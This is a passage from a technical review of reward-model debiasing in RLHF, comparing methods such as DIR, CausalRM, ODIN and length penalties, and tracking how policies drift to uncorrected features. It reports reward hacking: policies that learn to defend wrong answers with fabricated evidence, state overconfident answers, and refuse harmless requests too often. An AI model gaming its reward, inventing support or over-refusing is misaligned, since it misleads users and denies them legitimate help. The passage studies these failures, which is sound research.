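One of the paper's baselines is a simpler correction that subtracts 0.001 points from the reward for every token. Training with this penalty lowered the Llama-3.1 policy's average from 62.83 to 61.36 percent, and its GSM8K accuracy fell 8 points. The same penalty raised the Llama-3 policy's average from 55.68 to 56.54 percent, though the standard arm did better. A correction can therefore look harmful with one policy and harmless with another, which is one reason Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing against at least two reference policies of different origin.

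DIR tunes the strength of its correction on reward-model benchmarks. Making the correction ten times stronger raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style and quality conflict, from 47.9 to 64.4 percent, but lowered accuracy on the easy part from 88.9 to 74.9 percent. All the main experiments used the weaker setting, so the stronger one's effect on a policy is unknown. The paper also reports no PPO runs against the reward models it corrected for sycophancy or formatting.

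### Older methods and their re-runs

Most of the earlier experiments also used PPO and corrected only for length bias. Lamparth and colleagues collected these results along with re-runs by other groups, which were often less favorable.

The simplest method rebalances the preference data so that longer answers don't win more often than shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues (2024) found that policies trained this way won 57 percent of simulated comparisons with standard PPO on Stack and 44 percent on RLCD. On RLCD, rebalancing only reduced the reward model's correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.62, so overcorrecting for length probably didn't cause the loss there. When Bu and colleagues (2025) re-ran the method with GPT-4o as judge, it won 25 percent of comparisons and lost 45 percent. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before training.

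Shen and colleagues (2023) used a product of experts, in which a small second model trains alongside the reward model to capture the part of the preference data that length alone can explain, and is discarded before PPO. Human judges preferred the resulting policy to the standard one 57.5 percent of the time, counting ties as half. With two automated judges, the figures were 61.4 and 59.6 percent, and the answers were shorter in all six configurations. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the advantage on newer models. Their product-of-experts policies averaged 63.14 and 57.85 percent accuracy, against 63.31 and 56.94 for the standard arm, with slightly lower length-controlled win rates. The Skywork preference data that trained their reward models may explain part of this, because its preferred answers were already shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the small model would have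 had less length bias to capture.

ODIN (2024) gives the reward model two output heads, trains one to track length and the other to avoid it, and uses only the second as the reward. The paper compares Vicuna-7B policies trained with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler relative, at equal answer length. ODIN's policies scored higher than those from a standard reward model, but the scores came from comparing each policy with the starting policy, not with each other. Bu and colleagues compared the two arms directly at the same training step and found no advantage for ODIN, which won 28 percent of comparisons and lost 31, with answers of 206 tokens against 261. Both results can be right, because one comparison matched answer length and the other matched training step. On a 3-billion-parameter policy, Kim and colleagues found a length-controlled win rate of 12.2 percent for ODIN and 19.0 for the standard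 arm. The policy had scored 17.0 before any training, so ODIN's lower score may well reflect a faulty re-implementation.

Bu and colleagues reason that some questions call for long answers, so their own method, ALBM, keeps the length head and weights it according to the prompt. It beat the standard arm 37 percent to 28 percent, with somewhat shorter answers. When Li and colleagues tested ALBM, it raised average accuracy by less than a point on each policy. Its length-controlled win rate was higher than the standard arm's on one policy and lower on the other.

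Kim and colleagues report the largest gain, using their counterfactual pairs. After PPO, the length-controlled win rate was 37.2 percent, against 19.0 percent for the standard arm, again with shorter answers. The result comes from a single small policy and has no uncertainty estimate.

InfoRM (2024) passes the activations through a narrow bottleneck meant to keep only what helps predict preferences, without targeting a named feature. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, it left both policies about where they had started. In the math runs by Yang and colleagues, its accuracy was 20 points below the standard arm's on familiar problems and 33 points below on new ones. As PPO went on, the policy wrote truncated solutions without the marked final answer that the test checks. This is consistent with a reward model that favored short solutions.

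The comparison may have been unfair to InfoRM, however. Yang and colleagues ran it with its inventors' recommended compression weight of 0.1, while CausalRM used 0.001 for its own bottleneck and lost accuracy at 0.01. InfoRM did better in dialogue, where CausalRM's margin over it was much smaller than its margin over the standard arm. This suggests that InfoRM's policy was better than the standard arm's.

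*Beyond Reward Hacking*, the 2025 paper on causal reward models, targets concept bias rather than length in its PPO runs on Yelp and IMDB reviews. Concept bias occurs when a model ties a topic to a particular sentiment. The method penalizes differences in the distribution of the reward model's internal representations across groups that differ in the unwanted feature. One version of the penalty lowered concept bias and raised sentiment accuracy relative to the standard policies. Another version, which applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, lowered accuracy on IMDB by up to 21 points. Some of the standard policies had accuracy below 50 percent, and the paper reports no accuracy for the starting policy, so Lamparth and colleagues suspect that some runs may have failed.

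### The runs side by side

When a cell has two or three figures, they are in the same order as the policies, test sets or judges listed in that row. The survey does not include training lengths for the older runs.

| Method | Feature corrected | Policy and optimizer | Gold measure | Debiased | Standard | Point of comparison | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalRM | None named | Qwen2.5-Math-7B; PPO, 1 epoch | Accuracy: 2 familiar, 5 new math sets | 74.0%, 89.6% | 67.8%, 83.1% | Through training and at the end | Yang and colleagues |
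| CausalRM | None named | Qwen2.5-7B; PPO, 1 epoch | Qwen3-Max: familiar, new prompts | Wins 54.8%, 51.3% | Wins 12.1%, 16.1% | End of training | Yang and colleagues |
| InfoRM | None named | Qwen2.5-Math-7B; PPO, 1 epoch | Accuracy: 2 familiar, 5 new math sets | 48.0%, 49.9% | 67.8%, 83.1% | Through training and at the end | Yang and colleagues |
| DIR | Length | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B; PPO, 1 epoch | Mean accuracy, 9 benchmarks | 66.20%, 59.25% | 63.31%, 56.94% | End of training | Li and colleagues |
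| Product of experts | Length | Same two | Same | 63.14%, 57.85% | 63.31%, 56.94% | End of training | Li and colleagues |
| ALBM | Length | Same two | Same | 63.92%, 57.72% | 63.31%, 56.94% | End of training | Li and colleagues |
| InfoRM | None named | Same two | Same | 62.80%, 55.34% | 63.31%, 56.94% | End of training | Li and colleagues |
| Length penalty | Length | Same two | Same | 61.36%, 56.54% | 63.31%, 56.94% | End of training | Li and colleagues |
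| Product of experts, original | Length | Alpaca; PPO | Humans, AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | Preferred 57.5%, 61.4%, 59.6% | Remainder | One result per judge | Lamparth and colleagues |
| ODIN, original | Length | Vicuna-7B; PPO and ReMax | Score against starting policy | Higher | Lower | Equal answer length | Lamparth and colleagues |
| ODIN, re-run by Bu | Length | Vicuna-7B; PPO | GPT-4o | Wins 28% | Wins 31% | Same training step | Lamparth and colleagues |
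| ALBM, original | Length | Vicuna-7B; PPO | GPT-4o | Wins 37% | Wins 28% | Same training step | Lamparth and colleagues |
| Length balancing, re-run by Bu | Length | Vicuna-7B; PPO | GPT-4o | Wins 25% | Wins 45% | Same training step | Lamparth and colleagues |
| Length balancing, original | Length | PPO | Simulated preference: RLCD, Stack | Preferred 44%, 57% | Remainder | One result per dataset | Lamparth and colleagues |
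| Counterfactual pairs | Length | OpenLLaMA-3B; PPO | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 37.2% | 19.0% | One result | Lamparth and colleagues |
| ODIN, re-run by Kim | Length | OpenLLaMA-3B; PPO | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 12.2% | 19.0% | One result | Lamparth and colleagues |
| Causal reward model | Concept bias | PPO | Sentiment accuracy, Yelp and IMDB | Higher in one version, up to 21 points lower in the other | – | One result per setting | Lamparth and colleagues |

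Methods tend to do best in the papers that introduce them. This can happen without cheating, because researchers tune their own method more carefully than the baselines and choose data where the bias is strong enough to be worth removing.

The table also shows that little of this evidence comes from high optimization pressure. If the standard arm's gold reward has not yet peaked, a lead for the debiased arm shows that it learns faster, which corresponds to the coefficient a in the curves of Gao and colleagues. Resistance to exploitation corresponds to b, which becomes visible only after the standard arm's gold reward starts to fall.

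CausalRM's math run meets this condition. Accuracy with the standard reward model was already falling when training ended, and accuracy with the debiased model was still higher. The dialogue run comes close, since CausalRM's win rate over the starting policy held up through the epoch, and the paper describes its training as steadier. Both runs last a single epoch, and the curves are plotted against training progress instead of KL divergence, so neither shows where CausalRM would peak.

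The other runs either stop too early to show whether the gains hold or don't provide enough evidence to tell. DIR trains for a short epoch and updates few weights, and its single measurement at the end cannot show whether the standard arm was rising or falling. Bu and colleagues compare policies at the same training step, but optimization pressure also depends on how widely each reward model's scores are spread. ODIN's comparison covers a range of answer lengths, which helps separate quality from verbosity but does not vary optimization pressure.

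### Thirty papers surveyed

Lamparth and colleagues applied their own tests to 30 papers on correcting bias in preference learning. They checked whether the optimized policy's gold reward rose and whether each paper tracked untargeted features in that policy's outputs. No paper gave enough evidence to establish a clean success.

Five results show the gold reward falling in some setting. Two are the length-balancing results from Singhal and colleagues and the re-run by Bu and colleagues. The third comes from a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues, who added a length penalty to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On a summarization task with weak regularization, the penalty lowered the win rate from about 56 to about 45 percent.

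The remaining two, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* and *One Bias After Another*, fall short only in the re-evaluation by Lamparth and colleagues, the best-of-64 experiment covered in the previous section. In the calibration paper's own experiments, DPO on calibrated scores beat DPO on the original scores by about 9.5 points of length-controlled win rate on two Llama configurations and about 7 on two Gemma ones.

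Another twelve papers report an improved policy but do not track the untargeted features needed to interpret the improvement. They include the product-of-experts paper, ODIN, *Beyond Reward Hacking*, and papers by Kim et al. and Srivastava et al. The last thirteen give no usable measurement of how the correction changed the policy's gold reward.

"Five of 30" would be misleading as a failure rate, because one bad setting puts a paper among the five and no number of good settings can certify a method. The projection method counts even though it improved the win rate for four of five reward models. Bu and colleagues count because of a baseline they re-ran, although their own method produced gains. Among the five, only length balancing, a single method tested twice, lowered the gold reward of a policy trained against an explicit reward model.

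Where a paper reports no uncertainty, the survey goes by the sign of the change, so a small loss in a single run counts as a loss. It counts the twelve reported gains the same way. Park and colleagues call their drop statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Neither accounts for variation between training runs, because each setting was run only once. Li and colleagues later tried the same length-controlled DPO and found it slightly better than plain DPO. Its win rates over the starting policy were 46.6 percent on one model and 41.0 percent on the other, compared with 44.1 and 38.6 percent for plain DPO. All four policies were worse than the models they started from.

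The survey's main text describes the last thirteen as not measuring the policy-level change at all, but its table marks only one that way and the other twelve as "not isolated". Some of these twelve did train and evaluate policies, but changed other things at the same time or took their baselines from earlier papers, so they still provide some evidence about debiasing, though it is weaker.

The criteria are otherwise reasonable, and Lamparth and colleagues include their own method, the projection, among the five. The survey evaluates what each paper's evidence can support, so asking for untargeted features is fair even to papers that predate the request. A developer choosing between two reward models might reasonably settle for the one with the higher win rate, but the judge may share the bias that the policy has moved to. If a length correction makes answers sound more certain and the judge's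 scores favor certainty, the win rate rises even if the answers are no better.

A single accuracy benchmark can also miss the damage. In the survey's own GRPO run with a length penalty, multiple-choice accuracy stayed level while accuracy on open factual questions dropped.

Srivastava and colleagues measured how often the policy refused harmless requests when Crome chose among n of its answers. At every n they tried, the refusal rate was 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points higher than when the uncorrected reward model chose.

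## Does the policy move to features nobody corrected for, such as emojis, hedges and citations?

A policy can move to features nobody corrected for, but the evidence comes mainly from one experiment. When Lamparth and colleagues ran GRPO with a length penalty, the policy came to express more confidence in its answers. Researchers have shown that some reward models favor emojis, formatting, citations and invented evidence, and in some cases that policies learn to exploit these features. But none of the 30 papers in the survey by Lamparth and colleagues corrected a reward model and then counted any of these features in the trained policy's answers.

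### A length penalty in GRPO

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five from the best-of-64 experiment. The researchers left its weights alone and changed only the reward that reached the optimizer:

training reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens)/100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds. At λ = 8, an answer 50 tokens longer than another loses 4 points relative to it. Each run took 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public set of instructions. The runs used four answers per prompt, a cap of 256 tokens per answer and β = 0.02. As in the DIR runs, training changed only a small set of added weights.

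Afterward they gave every policy the same tests. They measured length on 50 new UltraFeedback prompts and accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA, they asked the policy for its best guess and, in the same reply, the probability that the guess was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each guess against the reference answer. To test sycophancy, they asked a question, pushed back on the answer and recorded whether the policy changed it.

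Expected calibration error is the average gap, across groups of answers with similar stated probabilities, between the stated probability and the share of answers that were right, so zero is ideal. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the stated probability is uninformative.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
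|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
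| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Right answers abandoned after pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |
| All answers changed after pushback | 0.72 | 0.67 (0.63–0.71) | 0.71 (0.67–0.75) | 0.70 (0.66–0.75) |

The ranges in parentheses are 95 percent confidence intervals. Answers became shorter as intended and MMLU accuracy didn't move, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have called the penalty a success. But at λ = 8, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4. Training without the penalty barely changed either, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues treat TriviaQA accuracy as the gold reward and stated confidence as a spurious feature, which makes the result a harmful case of bias substitution.

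The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points, and higher confidence for the other 4. Stating a higher probability does not make an answer wrong, so training for brevity must have damaged the answers in some other way. If a 4-point rise in confidence is too small to matter, the same result could reasonably be called overcorrection. The lower AUROC is better evidence of a change in how the policy expresses certainty, because it means the stated probabilities became a worse guide to which answers were right.

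More refusals could also have lowered the accuracy, but the researchers did not count them. They think this explanation is unlikely, partly because the judge grades against reference answers. But the judge would presumably mark a reply that declines to guess as wrong, so this grading method does not rule out refusals as a cause.

The interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Each run used 1,000 questions, so question sampling explains only about 3 points either way, and most of the width must come from differences between the four runs. Some seeds probably lost far more accuracy than others. An interval built by resampling only four runs also tends to be too narrow.

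At λ = 4 the effects point the same way but are too small to separate from noise. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to having only four seeds, but the harm may instead depend on how far the penalty shortens answers. Without a penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, partly because of the 256-token cap and probably also because the Skywork developers had already selected their preference data to discourage verbosity. The weaker penalty returned length to roughly where it started, with no clear harm. The stronger one pushed it 22 tokens below the start and did clear harm. A developer who only wanted to cancel the drift in length would have stopped near λ = 4. Nobody tried a λ of 1 or 2, or set λ by measuring how much this reward model overrates length.

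The sycophancy results show no trend. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the starting policy already gave in to pushback so often that it had little room to get worse. That can only be part of the explanation, since the policy still kept about a third of its right answers.

The experiment also gives only limited evidence about hedging. The researchers asked for a numerical probability on trivia questions. They did not count phrases such as "I think" or "it depends" in the policy's ordinary answers, so the run does not show that the policy stopped hedging there. They also did not check whether the reward model scored the trained policy's confident answers higher than its less confident ones. They suggest testing this by regressing score on stated confidence within each prompt, controlling for length, and expect the result to support their account.

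The result comes from one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the TriviaQA measures all depend on one judge. The correction subtracted a fixed penalty per token from the score of an unchanged reward model. DIR, CausalRM and the activation projection instead change the reward model itself. None of them keeps applying the same penalty per token however short the answer gets, so they might not do the same damage. They might do other damage, and nobody has run the same tests on them.

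A PPO experiment by Wu and colleagues (2023), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, gives some independent support. It used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. When the researchers gave relevance more weight, the answers got shorter and the factuality and completeness scores fell. But those scores came from the reward models used in training, so they don't establish that the answers were worse.

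### Over-cautious refusals

Length penalties may also leave a policy too cautious. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), by Yuchun Miao and colleagues, used one as a baseline in PPO. The training reward was

r(x, y) + (1 − length/N) · σ

where N is the maximum length allowed, and σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of the rewards in a batch. N was 250 for dialogue and 100 for summaries. Scaling by σ keeps the penalty in proportion to the reward model's own scores, which the fixed λ in the GRPO run does not do.

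Lamparth and colleagues describe these runs, which used Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B as policies and a different reward model from Skywork's. The penalized policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still fell late in training, so the length penalty did not prevent overoptimization. The remaining exploit was over-cautious refusal. Miao and colleagues showed this through examples and did not compare the number of refusals with that of an unpenalized policy. Refusals may have been just as common without the penalty, in which case the penalty exposed the problem rather than causing it.

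The formula suggests that the length penalty favors refusals if they are short, although Lamparth and colleagues call refusals a dimension that the penalty does not affect. With N = 250, a 25-token refusal gets a bonus of 0.9σ, while a helpful 225-token answer gets 0.1σ. The refusal therefore scores higher unless the reward model prefers the helpful answer by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

Two other results link debiasing to refusals. The first is the small rise in refusals under best-of-n selection with Crome. In the second, also reported by way of Lamparth and colleagues, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) tried to make a reward model less sensitive to style by giving some preference pairs more weight in training and others less. Accuracy fell by 44 points on one part of RM-Bench that tests responses to harmless prompts. The paper traced the loss to pairs given less weight, in which a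 long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. It trained no policy, so whether one would have learned to refuse more is unknown.

A length penalty can therefore push caution in either direction. In the GRPO run the policy stated more confidence, while in the PPO runs the remaining fault was excessive caution. Refusing on safety grounds is different from hedging on a factual question, but blunt answers and flat refusals are both short, so both incur little length penalty. Which one the policy learns presumably depends on what else the reward model favors.

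### What counts as evidence of drift

Debiasing has caused drift toward a feature if a policy trained against the debiased reward model produces more of that feature than a policy trained against the original. Neither a reward model scoring the feature highly on fixed pairs of answers nor a policy producing more of it when trained against an ordinary reward model implies this.

The Skywork reward model scores direct answers above hedged ones, but 600 steps of ordinary GRPO training with it as the reward barely changed the policy's stated confidence, which went from 0.81 to 0.80.

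| Feature | Do reward models favor it? | Do policies exploit it in ordinary training? | Do policies move to it after debiasing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence without hedges | Yes, all five tested | Mixed evidence | Yes, in one GRPO experiment |
| Refusals | One retrained model appears to | No controlled comparison | Examples in one set of runs, a small rise in another |
| Bold text and lists | Most do | Yes, when the reward model was deliberately biased | No test in the 30 papers |
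| Emojis | Some do, others penalize them | No controlled comparison | No test in the 30 papers |
| Links | Most do | No controlled comparison | No test in the 30 papers |
| Invented quotations and details | One audited model does | Yes, in one study with human evaluators | No test in the 30 papers |

Beyond the task measures, the survey found only two features of a policy's answers that any of the 30 papers tracked: length and refusals. A few papers that correct for more than length reported how long the answers were. With Crome, for instance, three rounds of DPO gave answers about 4 percent shorter than those of the policy trained with the uncorrected reward model, which is at least a sign that the policy did not become more verbose.

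### Hedges

*One Bias After Another* gives the most direct evidence that reward models dislike hedging. Its researchers took questions from four benchmarks and wrote each answer in two forms, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." A sensible reward model that can do the task should rank the four possibilities like this:

correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

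All five reward models violated the last inequality by significantly preferring a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Hedging the right answer also reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percent. The five include the Skywork model from the GRPO run.

The size of that penalty matters more than its direction. Under the ranking above, a hedged correct answer can score lower than a firm one, because readers benefit from a clear statement. But it should never score below a wrong answer. If it does, an unsure policy earns more reward by guessing firmly than by hedging.

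Part of reward models' preference for confident answers comes from human annotators. Zhou and colleagues (2024), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that annotators in preference datasets are biased against expressions of uncertainty. Hosking and colleagues (2024) found that annotators are also less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. Leng and colleagues (2025) showed that reward models score the same answer higher when it is followed by a higher numerical confidence. Correcting for some other feature leaves this preference in place.

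A length penalty also discourages hedges, because they take up tokens. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens long, so at λ = 8 the penalty lowers the reward by about 0.7 points, on top of whatever the reward model already deducts for doubt. Lamparth and colleagues offer this explanation for their GRPO result. It is plausible, but they didn't measure the hedges.

It is less clear whether ordinary RLHF makes policies more assertive. Hosking and colleagues reported that models trained with RLHF on their own outputs were rated more assertive than models tuned on fixed preference data, but these models also differed in base model and training data. Lamparth and colleagues saw no such rise without the length penalty. They point out that their run was much shorter and that an assertive tone differs from a stated probability, so the two findings don't really conflict.

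*One Bias After Another* also corrects the hedging bias, using the same projection method that removes a length direction to remove a direction that separates hedged answers from direct ones. After the correction, all five reward models scored hedged answers more favorably. They still scored direct answers higher on questions they ranked correctly, and they scored hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong, which is close to the ideal. These tests used fixed answers, so only a training run would show whether a policy trained against the corrected model would hedge just where it is unsure or everywhere.

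### Bold text, lists and emojis

Researchers have studied formatting more thoroughly than hedging. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers that contained a given pattern and made a copy of each with only that pattern removed. They then measured how often each of seven preference models favored the version with the pattern. A neutral model would favor it about 50 percent of the time. Each figure is based on 200 pairs, so a gap of less than about 7 points from 50 may be noise.

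| Preference model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Pairwise model | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | 47.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
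| Zephyr (DPO model) | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% | 21.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |

Six of the seven models favor bold text, most of them almost always. GPT-4 Turbo, the pairwise model and Skywork-Critic also strongly favor emojis, while FsfairX, Zephyr and OffsetBias penalize them. (Skywork-Critic is a generative judge, not the Skywork reward model from the GRPO run.) Whether the policy drifts toward emojis therefore depends on which reward model does the scoring.

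The last row is the closest the paper comes to testing debiasing. Another group made OffsetBias by further training FsfairX on data meant to remove several biases, none of them about formatting. Zhang and colleagues point out that the preference for lists grew from 68.5 to 84 percent, which on its own looks like one bias replacing another. But bold text, emojis and exclamation marks all moved toward neutral, links barely changed, and a mild preference for an affirmative tone became a stronger dislike of it. Averaged over the six patterns, the distance from 50 percent fell slightly, from 24 points to 21. The retraining strengthened some untargeted biases and weakened others, but the paper doesn't report the results of optimizing a policy against either reward model.

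A small amount of biased data is enough to give a reward model a formatting bias. Zhang and colleagues took UltraFeedback preference pairs and deleted every pair that contained a given format, such as lists or bold text. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected one was the same answer without it. The reward model favored lists 51 percent of the time without the added pairs, 71.5 percent when they made up 0.14 percent of the data, and 77.5 percent when they made up 0.7 percent. For bold text, the rate rose from 57.5 to 88 percent when the added pairs made up 0.7 percent of the data. That is at most about 500 pairs, since the full set had 71,600 before the deletions.

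This makes it easy for a debiasing method to introduce a formatting bias by accident. Several methods add synthetic pairs to the preference data, often many more than 500, and a language model usually writes them. If the improved answers in those pairs are also slightly more likely to contain bullet points, the reward model can learn to favor bullet points. Zhang and colleagues did not test this case. Their biased pairs differed only in the pattern, which is about as clear as a training signal can be, so a reward model would presumably learn the bias more slowly from pairs that also differ in other ways.

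They then trained policies against the biased reward models. In the first experiment, they sampled five answers to each of 59,000 prompts from Llama-3-8B-it, paired the best and worst by reward, and ran DPO on the pairs. Llama-3-8B-it already used bold text and lists heavily, and training against any of the four reward models made it use more of both, including the reward model trained on filtered data, which had shown no preference for lists and only a slight one for bold.

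Filtering the data is a form of debiasing, so in this last result a correction failed on the feature it targeted. But the policy could have learned to use lists even if the reward model gave them no credit. Answers with lists may also be more complete or better organized, so the highest-scoring of five answers could contain more lists, and DPO would then teach the formatting along with the content. The paper has no comparison policy trained against a reward model that used unfiltered data, so it's impossible to say whether the filtering helped at all.

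The second experiment started from a Llama-3-8B model that used much less formatting, and it used the reward model biased toward both patterns. The researchers compared DPO on a single batch of 60,000 prompts with an iterative version that used three sets of 20,000 and sampled new answers from the updated policy for each set. After the first 20,000 prompts, the iterative version used about as much formatting as the single-batch version did after all 60,000, and its formatting increased with each later round. PPO also ended with more formatting than single-batch DPO. Training that keeps sampling from the changing policy amplifies the bias faster, so a check for drift that uses only fixed samples will probably understate the drift in a full training run.

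Zhang and colleagues built a reward model with both formatting biases removed, using ODIN's two-head design with formatting in place of length. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data favored bold text 89 percent of the time and lists 92.5 percent. The corrected model favored them 50.5 and 53 percent of the time, and its accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same. Deleting all pairs that contained either pattern was just as effective against the bias, but it removed 57 percent of the data and lowered accuracy on the benchmark's harder chat questions from 71.4 to 64.4 percent.

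Rare features were harder to remove than common ones. The correction penalizes the correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words in a batch of answers, but fewer than 2 percent of answers contain bold text. Many batches have none, which makes the correlation unstable or undefined. With a modest penalty, accuracy on easy chat questions fell from 98.3 to 84.2 percent. Grouping the pairs that contain bold text and skipping the penalty for batches without it brought accuracy back to 98 percent. Links are about as rare, appearing in roughly 1 to 3 percent of answers in the preference datasets, so a correction for links would have the same problem.

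This work doesn't show whether the policy drifts to other features, for two reasons. First, when the researchers corrected for bold text alone, they reported the reward model's new preference for bold but not for lists, and when they corrected for lists alone, they reported only the preference for lists. Lists are the obvious substitute for bold text, so a reader can't tell whether the preference moved. Second, they trained no policy against the corrected reward model. They used it instead to rank existing chat models, and the four Llama-based models each dropped by one to three places while both Claude models rose. According to the survey by Lamparth and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Cai and colleagues also tested the reward model for format bias but didn't check whether the result carried over to the policy.

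GPT-4 Turbo favors all six patterns in the table, which is a further problem for studies of length correction because many of them use a GPT-4 model as their judge. A length-controlled win rate does not adjust for bold text, lists or emojis, so a policy could raise its win rate by replacing long paragraphs with short bulleted ones. Zhang and colleagues found that people also prefer bold text and lists, usually less strongly than GPT-4 does, and that they don't share its preference for emojis and links.

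### Citations and invented support

*From Lists to Emojis* tests links, which are the closest it comes to citations. Four of the seven models favored answers with links 64.5 to 87.3 percent of the time, and OffsetBias did so 62 percent of the time. Zephyr's 58 percent is close to noise, and ArmoRM favored answers with links only 27 percent of the time. The test removes the link and keeps the rest of the answer, so the link itself accounts for the difference in score. The test doesn't show whether a reward model can tell a real source from one that the policy made up.

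An audit of the Skywork reward model from the GRPO run suggests that it often gives answers higher scores for features that make them worse. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) searched for features that the reward model overrates, using only its scores. The method rewrites an answer to add a candidate feature while holding its length constant, then compares the two versions using both the reward model and a strong language model. Lamparth and colleagues report that 10 of 17 candidate features raised the reward model's score even though the language model preferred the answer without them. These included triple spaces between words, a fabricated quotation attributed to a named official, and invented supporting details.

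The rewrites kept length constant, so length bias doesn't explain the result, and a length correction would not be expected to remove it. The judge is a language model with its own preferences, but it is hard to see how a fabricated quotation could improve an answer by any reasonable standard. The test covered five synthetic topics, and the researchers caution that a policy may not learn every bias its reward model has. A triple space between words, for example, may be too rare in the policy's answers for training to reinforce it.

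There is evidence that policies learn to invent support for their answers. Wen and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Lamparth and colleagues, studied models trained with RLHF whose answers were judged by human evaluators with limited time. The models learned to defend wrong answers with fabricated or selectively chosen evidence and subtle fallacies. The evaluators approved more of their answers, although the answers were barely more correct. The study used ordinary RLHF without debiasing, so it shows exploitation but doesn't show whether policies move to uncorrected features after debiasing.

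None of the 30 surveyed papers tests whether a policy drifts toward citations or invented support after debiasing. The GRPO run doesn't test this either, because the trivia questions asked only for a guess and a probability, which left no place for a source, and the researchers did not check the longer answers for made-up details. A length penalty might reduce such details, because a quotation adds tokens. But a correction for hedging or flattery would not penalize a quotation, and the Skywork model would presumably keep rewarding it.

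## How well does accuracy on a fixed benchmark predict what optimization will do?

Benchmark accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling fairly well and the results of policy training less well. It is a poor guide for comparing two reward models with nearly the same accuracy. Debiasing often produces such pairs, because correcting for one feature usually changes overall accuracy little.

Accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Measuring it takes little compute, since the answers and labels already exist and no policy training is needed. A few groups have measured how well it predicts the results of policy optimization.

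### Measured correlations

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. (This is a different team from the Wen and colleagues who found RLHF-trained models inventing evidence.) Each reward model then served as the gold model for the other nine, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs.

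For every pairing they computed accuracy on RewardBench, an older benchmark of fixed answer pairs. They also optimized a policy against the proxy and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

recovered share = (gold reward of the policy optimized against the proxy − gold reward of the starting policy) / (gold reward of the policy optimized against the gold model itself − gold reward of the starting policy)

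A value of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold model, and a negative value means it made the policy worse. The paper uses this number to measure regret, the shortfall from the best achievable policy, although higher values are better. The experiments optimized the policy with best-of-1,280 sampling (at most about 6.2 nats of KL divergence) and with PPO without a KL penalty.

| Agreement between accuracy and recovered share | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
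|---|---|---|
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Chance that the more accurate of two reward models gives the better policy | 83% | 73% |

The last row restates the Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Accuracy is clearly useful, since a coin flip would score 50 percent. But a developer who always picked the more accurate of two reward models would pick the wrong one for PPO about a quarter of the time.

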